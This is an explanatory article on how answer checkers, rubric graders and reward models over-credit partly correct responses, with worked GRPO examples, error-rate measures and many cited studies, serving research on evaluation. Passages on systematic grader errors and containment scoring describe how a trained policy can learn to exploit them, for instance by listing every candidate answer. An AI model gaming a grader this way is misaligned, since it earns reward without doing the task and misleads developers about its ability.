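# Whether reward models give credit to partly correct responses as if they were wholly correct

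## What it means to over-credit a partly correct response

A grader is a program or model that reads a language model's response and returns a score. Developers use graders to test models and to train them by making high-scoring responses more likely. People can grade too, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends calibrating automatic graders against human experts. But human grading is slow and expensive, so programs and models do most of it.

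Many responses are only partly correct, meaning they get some required part right but leave something out, mix in something false or irrelevant, or reach a right result by bad reasoning. A grader over-credits such a response by scoring it as if it were wholly correct.

### The kinds of grader

An answer checker compares a response with a reference answer known to be right. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, the checker usually extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. For computer code, a set of tests that the code must pass replaces the reference. The crudest checkers only look for a string of text. One operation in *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for a grading service it is now retiring, returns 1 whenever the response contains the reference, regardless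 of what else the response contains.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how developers train the most common type on pairs of responses in which a judge has preferred one to the other. The model assigns scores r(A) and r(B), and training adjusts it so that the probability of a judge preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding five to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "wholly correct". A reward model therefore over-credits a partly correct response when it scores that response at least as high as a wholly correct response to the same prompt. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, contrast this kind of ranking with labelling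 a single response right or wrong against a reference answer.

A rubric grader judges a response on each weighted criterion separately and adds up the results. The grading prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) requires a true or a false for each criterion, so one that the response half meets must be marked as either met or unmet. The same paper uses a step checker, which takes each step of a worked solution in turn and decides whether it is logically correct. Lambert calls a reward model trained to do this a process reward model. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it misses reasoning errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

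For AI systems that do research, Anthropic suggests combining groundedness checks, which test whether sources support the claims in a response, with coverage checks, which test whether the response includes specified key facts. Both are needed because a response could have support for every sentence and still leave out half of what the user asked for.

### How a score trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, in four steps. The policy generates several responses to one prompt. The grader scores each of them. The algorithm then calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Finally, an update makes the policy more likely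 to produce responses with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative advantages.

Suppose the prompt is "A film starts at 7:40 and runs for 95 minutes. When does it end, and can I catch the 9:30 bus from outside the cinema?" The full answer is 9:15, and yes. The policy produces four responses: one complete, one that gives the correct time but ignores the bus, and two that are wrong. If the grader requires both parts, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The complete response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the grader also accepts the incomplete response, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then encourages the incomplete response exactly as much as the complete one, whereas it would have discouraged it under the stricter grading.

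### Four partly correct responses

Omission is only one way for a response to the cinema question to be partly correct. The table gives an example of each.

| Response | What is wrong | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It ends at 9:15." | Omits the bus | Fail | Pass: what is there is right |
| "It ends at 9:15, so you can catch the 9:30 bus with half an hour to spare." | Adds a false statement | Fail | Pass: both parts are present |
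| "It ends at 9:15, so you can catch the 9:30 bus. Ninety-five minutes is 5,700 seconds." | Adds irrelevant matter | Fail only if the standard requires a focused answer | Pass |
| "Ninety-five minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. 7:40 plus 1:25 is 9:15, so yes, you can catch the bus." | Two slips cancel out | Fail if the standard covers the working | Pass |

Real graders disagree on each row. For omissions, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test of short factual questions, instructs the grader to mark "Malia" incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a grader for scientific answers, likewise marks a partial match on a multi-part answer incorrect. By contrast, the judge prompt in *CARE-3D* (2026), which concerns questions about three-dimensional scenes, does not require a list of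 objects to be complete unless the question asks for all of them. Admitting that an answer is incomplete can also change the grade. Under the shortened SimpleQA instructions in *DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026), a response that gives Malia's name and admits to not knowing the other should be graded "not attempted" rather than "incorrect".

Strict graders treat false additions similarly. In the version of the template used by *SealQA* (2025), "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect even though it names both daughters. A check for only the daughters' first names would pass it.

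True but unrequested information is harder to judge, and otherwise strict grading instructions differ on how to treat it. The SimpleQA template, which *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints, accepts a response that adds both daughters' dates of birth. The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) grade "28.1 million" as only a "partial answer" where the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. The rubric in *RPRA* (2026) grades irrelevance separately and gives a middle grade to responses that answer the query but include tangential information.

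Irrelevant matter is clearly a fault when the user has ruled it out. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research agents, includes a prompt that asks for a comma-separated list of countries and no additional text. An addition that undermines the answer is a different fault. The paper's example is "Canberra or Sydney" as the capital of Australia, which includes the right city without settling on it. The 5,700 seconds don't undermine the answer. They take the reader a moment to read, and whether a grader should deduct points for that depends on what the response is for.

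The fourth response may not contain an error that the grader should catch. Gupta and Joshi argue that a right answer reached through flawed steps should not earn credit if the designer wants the score to reflect valid reasoning, but that designers usually want only a right final answer. Under that narrower standard, the grader is correct to pass the fourth response. The pass becomes over-crediting when someone treats it as evidence that the policy can convert minutes into hours.

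### The standard decides what counts as an error

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort responses into eight classes, including partial answers, correct answers with valid additions, and correct answers with false additions. In their view, "there is no taxonomy-free notion of how correct an open-ended answer is". They rank valid additions above omissions and omissions above false additions, but allow that some users may want to rank omissions above valid additions.

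Their data show how much hangs on the choice. Human annotators classified the responses of three older models to about 1,000 educational questions. Adding up their counts under three possible standards gives these totals of responses that would pass:

| Standard | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing missing or added | 614 | 418 | 586 |
| Also allow valid additions | 827 | 532 | 811 |
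| Also allow partial answers | 864 | 783 | 884 |

GPT-4o leads under the first two standards and Qwen3-8B under the third. Moving from the second standard to the third adds 251 passes for Gemini and 37 for GPT-4o, because Gemini left things out far more often. Each response had only one annotator, so I would not rely on the small gap between GPT-4o and Qwen, but a few disputed labels could not explain the much larger change in Gemini's total.

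### The same distinctions for evidence

A response might claim "Tonight's film starts at 7:40 and runs for 95 minutes" and cite the cinema's website. If the cited passage reads "The box office closes at 7:40. Parking is free for the first 95 minutes", it contains both figures but supports neither half of the claim. A passage that reads "Tonight's film starts at 7:40" supports half of it, and a passage that repeats the whole claim supports all of it. The cinema's forty-page programme for the season also supports all of it, in one line on page 31.

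A checker that matches words would accept all four passages. A checker that looks for something relevant would reject the parking notice but still accept the passage that gives only the starting time. Accepting such partial support is the typical way to over-credit evidence. To avoid it, the checker has to test each part of the claim, and it may then report full, partial or no support instead of a yes or no. The long programme fully supports the claim, so it passes if support is the only standard, but it might fail if a reader must also be able to check the claim in reasonable time. Anthropic notes that even "well-sourced" depends on context, since a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards.

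### Partial reward is a design choice

Over-crediting is an error, whereas partial reward is an intermediate score that a designer deliberately gives to a partly correct response. Anthropic recommends partial reward for tasks with several components. For example, a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. For some questions with several answers, *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) gives a model that finds k of n correct answers a score of k/n, with a penalty if it offers more than n answers.

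In the cinema example, a score of 0.5 for the response that ignores the bus would give it an advantage of about +0.30, against +1.51 for the complete response. Training would still encourage the incomplete response, but only about a fifth as strongly. Whether partial credit helps has to be tested. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a small model on prompts with two constraints and compared half a point per satisfied constraint with all-or-nothing scoring. When the model started out much better at one constraint, partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier one. When it was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both scoring methods tended to work.

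Partial reward can become over-crediting when someone later converts the score into a pass or reads it as one. A sample grader in OpenAI's documentation gives 0.5 to an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference and also sets the pass threshold at 0.5. The judge in *Harness Annealing* (2026) awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. A response with the minimum of 1 for completeness and full marks elsewhere would total 81 out of 100 and look like a good answer to a reader who doesn't see the breakdown.

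Reported results have the same ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues score lists of answers by F1, which combines the share of submitted items that are right with the share of right items that the agent found. The best agent in their tests averaged 81.9 on F1, but that is not the share of its responses that were fully correct, which was only 66.1%. In *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, giving half credit for incomplete selections on multiple-answer questions raised every model's score even though the answers were the same. The comparison suggested that the models more often missed correct options than chose wrong ones.

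### False positives, false negatives and J

A grader applying a pass-or-fail standard can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the probability that it passes a response that fails the standard, and the false-negative rate is the probability that it fails a response that meets the standard. If the standard requires a wholly correct response, over-crediting a partly correct one is a false positive.

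Together the two rates determine how much a score tells the policy. Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. Responses that meet the standard then score 0.9 on average, and responses that do not score 0.2. Training works by comparing responses, so what matters is the gap of 0.7, and in general the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

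Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose scores carry no information about which responses are good, and negative for one whose scores favour bad responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model grader had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

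J is the factor by which random grading errors shrink the training signal. This result is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, introduces another factor. More importantly, the result assumes that errors are random, meaning that every response that fails the standard has the same chance of passing. Over-crediting often violates this assumption. A grader that doesn't detect missing parts will repeatedly pass the response that ignores the bus but reliably reject one that gives the wrong time. Gupta and Joshi call this kind of error systematic because it depends on a property of the response, which a policy can learn to produce.

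## How over-crediting is measured, and why average agreement hides it

Suppose people have carefully graded 1,000 responses and found 700 wholly correct, 100 partly correct and 200 wrong. An automatic grader then passes or fails each response, and it should pass only the wholly correct ones.

| True grade | Responses | Passed | Failed | Grader's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly correct | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0% |
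| Partly correct | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

The grader agrees with the human grades on 900 of the 1,000 responses, or 90%, but gets every partly correct response wrong. Its false-positive rate is 33%, since it passes 100 of the 300 responses that should fail, and J is 0.67. The 700 easy passes raise the agreement figure. If the test had contained 20 partly correct responses and 280 wrong ones, the same grader's agreement would have been 98%.

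Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose graders by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on good responses and on bad ones. The two measures always rank graders in the same order. In one of the paper's cases, two graders looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first grader caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%, but the second had the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) because it raised fewer false alarms on harmless responses. The first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

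J changes with the share of bad responses that are partly correct, but not with the share of good responses in the test. The grader in the table would have a J of 0.93 with 20 partly correct responses and 280 wrong ones, but a J of 0.33 with 200 partly correct and 100 wrong. To measure over-crediting, a developer therefore has to look at the partly correct responses separately.

### Reading the grades row by row

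The simplest way to measure over-crediting is to keep a table with a row for each true grade and a column for each grade given. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, made one for the model Qwen 2.5-72B, which sorted students' answers to science questions into five grades. Its most common error was confusing "partially correct" with "correct", in both directions. Overall, the model was more lenient than the human graders, and it often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two grades to 57% with five. Some drop is expected because more grades allow more ways to be wrong, so where the errors fall in the table is more informative to a developer than the drop itself.

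The direction of a grading error matters because graders can also be too harsh on partly correct work. With the baseline prompt in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the grader sometimes withheld credit for partly correct mathematical ideas. If a grader is too harsh on one question and too lenient on another, the total can look accurate, so *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) breaks down its graders' bias by exam question.

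### Errors in the middle of the scale

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) measured grading error at each level of answer quality. In the study, 152 high-school students explained in writing how smoking and anaemia each make exercise harder. A biology education expert checked every answer for ten required elements, giving a score from 0 to 10. A second expert, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and a smaller language model then checked for the same elements. The GPT and Claude models were given ten graded examples of each element, while the researchers had trained the smaller model on answers from 669 other students. The table shows the average number of elements on which each grader disagreed with the first expert.

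| Question and expert's score | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Trained model | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 0 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Smoking, 5 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Smoking, 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia, 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 5.57 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Anaemia, 5 | 2.33 | 2.22 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| Anaemia, 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.18 | 0.09 |

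Both GPT models stayed close to the expert on empty and complete answers but misjudged two or three elements in half-right ones. Claude showed a milder version of this pattern on the smoking question but was unreliable at every level on the anaemia question. The second expert's average disagreement did not exceed 0.67 at any score, so the half-right answers were not especially ambiguous to people who knew the rubric.

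The error at middle scores is larger than fixed error rates would produce. If a grader missed elements that were present at one fixed rate and credited absent ones at another, its error would change in a straight line between a score of 0 and a score of 10. On the smoking question, GPT-4o would then make about 0.4 errors at a score of 5, but the researchers found 2.4. GPT-4o was evidently much worse at judging an element when the answer as a whole was half right. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that very good and very bad answers give clearer signals, while those in between require more interpretation of the rubric. With only two examples per element instead of ten, GPT-4o's error at a score of 5 rose to 3.5.

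These figures count both over-crediting and under-crediting, and the researchers leave the direction of the errors in the middle of the scale to future work. At the ends, a grader can only over-credit an answer that has none of the ten elements and can only under-credit one that has all of them. Claude must therefore have given the empty anaemia answers an average of 5.57 points and the complete ones 7.82. For anaemia answers that deserved 1 point, it disagreed with the expert on an average of 4.90 elements. At most one of those can be an element it missed, so it credited an average of at least 3.90 that were not there. At a score of 5, the same arithmetic doesn't show which kind of error was more common. Earlier studies that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite found GPT-4 too lenient on short answers in Finnish university courses and in introductory physics. Over-crediting is therefore a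 reasonable guess for the middle, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The individual figures are also rough, because the 152 answers average only about 14 for each of the eleven possible scores.

All such measurements also depend on the human grades, and people can disagree about partial cases, including whether a source supports all of a claim or only part of it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping items by how much the human graders agreed, then comparing the automatic grader with a held-out human grader in each group.

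### Planted faults, rankings and pass marks

Researchers can rely less on human grades by planting the faults themselves. They take a response known to be complete, delete one required fact or insert one false statement, and give the grader both versions. A grader that scores the damaged version as highly as the original has missed the fault, because nothing else differs. Researchers have built such pairs from clinical notes. This method shows which faults a grader misses, but not how often a policy produces them, because the tester chose what to plant.

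The result also depends on whether the grader sees the two versions together. Suppose a grader scores responses to the cinema question from 0 to 1. It gives 0.95 to the complete response, 0.85 to the one that ignores the bus and 0.10 to one with the wrong time. It ranks all three correctly, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it passes the incomplete response. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 would solve this for the cinema question. But on a harder prompt, the same grader might give 0.80 to a complete response and 0.60 to an incomplete one, and both would fail. No single pass mark works for both prompts, even though the grader ranks the responses to each correctly.

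In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models that rated single responses without a reference answer bunched their scores near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. Showing a model two responses together can reduce this bunching. A grader that does well on pairs can therefore notice a fault when it has a better response to compare with, but it may still pass the faulty response when grading it alone.

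### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested pass-or-fail judgments by language models on a task with many acceptable answers. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each comment was valid. People graded the comments from six of the models, producing about 6,000 verdicts.

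Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so missing them hardly affected overall accuracy. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would have a J of 0.21 and agree with people about 91% of the time, slightly less than a program that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones, so its J is 0.37 and its agreement is about 82%. Choosing a judge by agreement would therefore rule out Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was the best at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

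Some of the invalid comments were partly correct, since a comment can identify the right bug but propose a fix that doesn't work. Jain and colleagues do not count these separately. They divide invalid comments into wrong suggestions (about 80%) and references to code the student never wrote. The study is strong evidence that judges passed bad feedback, but it can't show how much of this was over-crediting of partly correct comments.

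The judges' errors were not random. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 20% of them, only about 4% would have done so. Some comments evidently had properties that misled every judge, as expected if the errors were systematic.

### Judging without a reference answer

The Singapore judges had no approved feedback to compare the comments with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the effect of a missing reference by having models judge answers in three languages with and without one. Without a reference, the judges tended to over-credit incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human grades showed that the changes were generally improvements. The 85% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to how the typical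 judge behaves, and the finding covers incorrect answers in general rather than partly correct ones specifically.

A more recent model made a different mix of errors. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells, and calculated the correct answers from a database. When given the correct answer, Opus judged 99.4% of the answers correctly. When given only the passages that the answering system had retrieved, it marked 20.8% of the answers correct, while 20.4% actually were.

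That near-perfect average hid large errors. Opus rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and passed 8.9% of the wrong ones, but wrong answers were about four times as common, so the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. At those rates, they cancel exactly when 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.332), or 21%, of the answers are correct, and the true share happened to be very close to that. If 60% of the answers had been correct, the same error rates would have produced a reported score of about 44%.

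### Correcting an average for known errors

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can try to undo their effect on the average. Let θ be the true share of responses that meet the standard, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The grader passes a share 1 − b of the good responses and a share a of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

p = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

Solving for θ gives

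θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b) = (p − a) / J.

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models, estimating a and b from a calibration set of responses that people have also graded. For the grader at the start of this section, p is 0.8, a is 0.333 and b is 0, so the formula gives the correct θ, 0.7.

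Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works even if the share of good responses differs between the calibration set and the new data. But a and b must stay the same, and over-crediting can change them. Suppose the developer uses the same grader and correction on two new models, each of which gets exactly 700 of 1,000 responses wholly correct.

| | Wholly correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Reported pass rate | Corrected |
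|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 700 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 70% |
| Model A | 700 | 250 | 50 | 95% | 92.5% |
| Model B | 700 | 0 | 300 | 70% | 55% |

Model A's failed responses are usually partly correct, and Model B's never are. The grader treats each type of response as it did before, but its false-positive rate is now 83% for Model A and 0% for Model B, while the correction still uses 33%. The uncorrected scores differ by 25 points when they should be equal. The correction widens the gap to 37.5 points because it divides by J, which magnifies any difference that the 33% rate doesn't account for.

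In the solar-cell study, when Opus saw only the question and the answer, it passed 11.1% of wrong answers overall, but 46.6% of those from a system that could query a database. It reported that system's accuracy as 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. Using the overall error rates in the formula would adjust the 66.4% to 95%, which is even further from the true figure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that such a correction can reinforce a wrong conclusion about which of two models is better. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen,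 with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for one judge and 0.18 against 0.53 for the other. Partial correctness did not cause this failure, since the answers were simply right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies when it does.

Correcting with shared error rates does sometimes work. Jain and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of the correction to their 14 judges, using human grades for five of the six feedback-writing models. They then predicted, to within 1.2 percentage points, what share of the sixth model's comments were valid. They acknowledge that a judge's error rates might vary with the type of error or the model that made it.

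Lee and colleagues offer two extensions for unstable error rates. A developer can estimate the rates separately for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, or replace the two rates with a full table of three or more grades. Neither would fix the problem with the grader in the example. Using separate rates for partly and wholly correct responses would require sorting new responses into those groups, which is the grading that the correction is meant to avoid. The larger table would fail because this grader gives both groups the same verdict, so no calculation on its verdicts can separate them.

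The remaining option is to have people grade a sample of each new model's responses. PPI++, the method that did best in Fiedler's tests, starts from the average human grade on that sample and uses the automatic grader only to refine it. The lower the grader's J, the less weight it gets. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead as 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

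## Comparing a response with a reference answer

Giving a grader the correct answer helps a great deal, as the solar-cell study showed. But the grader still needs a rule for how much of that answer a response must include and what else it may include. For example, the reference answer to "Which prime numbers are less than 7?" is {2, 3, 5}. The response {2, 3} is incomplete, and the response {2, 3, 5, 7} wrongly adds 7. Whether either passes depends on how the checker extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference.

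### Extracting and normalising

If a response ends with "so the primes are 5, 3 and 2", extraction isolates the three numbers and normalisation puts them in a standard order. Checkers for mathematics also use symbolic algebra to simplify expressions, as Tao, Kulikov and colleagues describe in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025).

Normalising an answer requires assumptions about what the question requires. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which a response of "6.79" matches a reference of 6.79 newton metres because the question already specified the unit. It also points out that 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem.

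Extraction can make a hedged response look wholly correct. If a response ends with "12, or possibly 15" and the checker extracts only the first number, the response passes when the reference is 12. AutoVerifier uses fixed code where it can and a language model for the rest. Its rules for invalid or conflicting outputs contributed more to its accuracy than any other group, although removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.43 percentage points.

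### Three comparison rules

Exact match passes a response only if the normalised answer equals the reference. Containment passes it if everything in the reference appears in the response. A language-model judge reads the question, the reference and the response, then applies whatever standard its prompt sets.

A checker can also score a list by F1, which combines precision (the share of the response's items that are right) and recall (the share of the reference's items that the response includes):

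F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the two responses and to a third that lists every whole number from 1 to 10, assuming the judge follows its prompt.

| Rule | {2, 3} | {2, 3, 5, 7} | {1, 2, …, 10} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Containment | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Judge that passes any answer covering the reference | Fail | Pass | Pass |
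| Judge that also rejects false additions | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Containment gives full credit to any list that includes 2, 3 and 5, such as {2, 3, 5, 7}. Careless implementation can make it more lenient. For example, a checker that searches raw text will find the "2" inside "12", so "12, 3, 5" passes. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which a response passes if it contains any one of the listed references. That makes sense when the references are alternative names for one thing, but if a dataset stored 2, 3 and 5 as separate references, a response of "2" would pass.

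F1 gives neither of the first two responses full credit, but it ranks the one with too many items above the incomplete one. FactForm, a grader from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), would usually rank the incomplete one higher. A language model fills in a short form about the response, and a program converts the form into a score. Before a small adjustment, an incomplete list gets 0.6 if the evidence the grader retrieves is inconclusive, while a list with a false item gets at most 0.25.

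The rules also create different incentives to guess. Suppose a policy has correctly identified 2 and 3, and exactly one number is missing. Stopping at {2, 3} gives an F1 of 0.80. Adding a guess gives 1 if the guess is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 40%. Under exact match, the incomplete answer scores 0, so a guess can only help. Under containment, the policy can add every candidate number without lowering its score.

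### How often the rules err

Feng and colleagues measured both kinds of error on short factual questions. In a pilot study, two language models were told to answer questions concisely, and people judged 141 of the answers right or wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Containment was the better grader by J (0.76 against 0.58), though 26 wrong answers are too few to measure its false-positive rate well.

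A larger test used answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing. Some graders gave intermediate scores, so the table shows average credit. For a grader that only passes or fails answers, these figures are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
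| Language model, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did far worse here than in the pilot, probably because the five systems often wrote full sentences. The language model that gave right-or-wrong verdicts did better than containment on both kinds of error, so a judge isn't necessarily more lenient than a simple rule. BEM shows how lenient a grader can be when it measures only similarity of meaning. But the study does not report partly correct answers separately, and most of its questions ask for a single fact. A judge that rarely accepts the wrong author for a book may still accept an answer that gives only two of the three names required.

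References can also be incomplete. When Feng and colleagues audited 60 of the pilot answers, they found three correct ones whose reference covered only part of the question. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end. An exact-match checker would reject the full answer and pass a response that gave only the end, so even a strict comparison would over-credit the partial response because of the incomplete reference.

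### When o3 accepted an incomplete set

Tao and colleagues compared three rule-based checkers with OpenAI's o3 model on six mathematical answers. The simplest checker rejected all six, and the widely used library Math-Verify accepted two. A version of Math-Verify built into the training software verl accepted five, and o3 accepted all six. The answer that only o3 accepted gave only some of the solutions. The other five differed from the reference answers mainly in form, for example by listing the same numbers in a different order or renaming the variables in a formula.

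These six illustrative cases show that o3 can over-credit an incomplete set, but not how often it does. They also show that a checker can accept reformatted answers and still reject an incomplete one, as verl's version did.

In a test on 750 responses to hard-to-grade mathematics problems, the simplest checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct responses and 0.3% of the wrong ones. Verl's version of Math-Verify accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. A small language model trained to verify answers accepted 49.5% of the correct responses and 6.3% of the wrong ones. Strict grading therefore rejects many correct responses because of poor normalisation, which developers can improve without accepting incomplete answers.

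The best rule-based checker marked almost a third of the correct responses wrong. Such errors can hinder training, because if a checker gives every response in a GRPO group a score of 0, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Tao and colleagues used verl's checker to train a small model on 2,000 problems that they had selected because sample answers failed the check. The model's average on four mathematics tests fell from 48.2% to 47.4%. Training on problems with easily checked answers instead raised it to 58.3%.

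Comparing a response with a reference answer involves a tradeoff between rejecting correct answers in unusual forms and accepting answers that leave something out or add too much. A language model can recognise an equivalent answer that no rule covers, such as a paraphrase, but the same flexibility lets it accept an answer that is only similar to the reference.

### Which faults judges catch

Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers to trivia questions by type and measured how many of each type two judges rejected. Both judges had the reference answers.

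| Fault | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Lists too many | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Lists too few | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The paper's example of an insufficiently specific answer is "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without their numbers, for a question about the Tudor monarchs. The judges usually accepted such answers. They were better at detecting missing list items but still accepted 20% and 40% of the lists that were too short. The exact rates are unreliable because these models are old and each of the two list faults made up less than 3% of the sample. The large gap between wrong names and vague ones is better evidence that partly correct answers were harder to grade than plainly wrong ones.

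Thakur and colleagues also estimated whether each judge's errors tended to be passing wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P and otherwise passes the response with probability L, whether or not it is correct. The false-positive rate is then (1 − P)L and the false-negative rate is (1 − P)(1 − L), which makes J equal to P. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both had a P of 0.87, but L was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama. The two judges are therefore equally informative by J, but Llama is more likely to over-credit, since it would pass about 12% of wrong answers and reject 1% of correct ones, while GPT-4 Turbo would pass 9% and reject 4%.

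### What the grading prompt asks for

The wording of a grading prompt can decide whether a response passes when it adds false items to a correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". If the reference answer is {2, 3, 5}, a response of {2, 3, 5, 7} passes because it covers the reference and the prompt has no separate condition against false additions. This may do little harm when a question has one short answer, but it makes the prompt a poor choice for grading lists.

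The SimpleQA-style template in *SealQA* requires a correct answer to "fully contain the important information" in the reference and not contradict it. If the reference is {2, 3, 5}, the first condition excludes {2, 3}, and the second excludes {2, 3, 5, 7} if the judge recognises that the extra 7 conflicts with the reference. However, the judge must decide which information is important. A related prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also allows a response to omit information that a reader could clearly infer from the question, such as a unit the question specified.

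A third option is a separate grade for partly correct answers. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), a test of data analysis, grades answers as correct, partial or incorrect, but counts only correct answers towards the reported accuracy. One question asks which column of a table has an effect that rises and then falls, and at what value the effect peaks. A judge could grade a response with the right column but the wrong peak as partial, without passing it.

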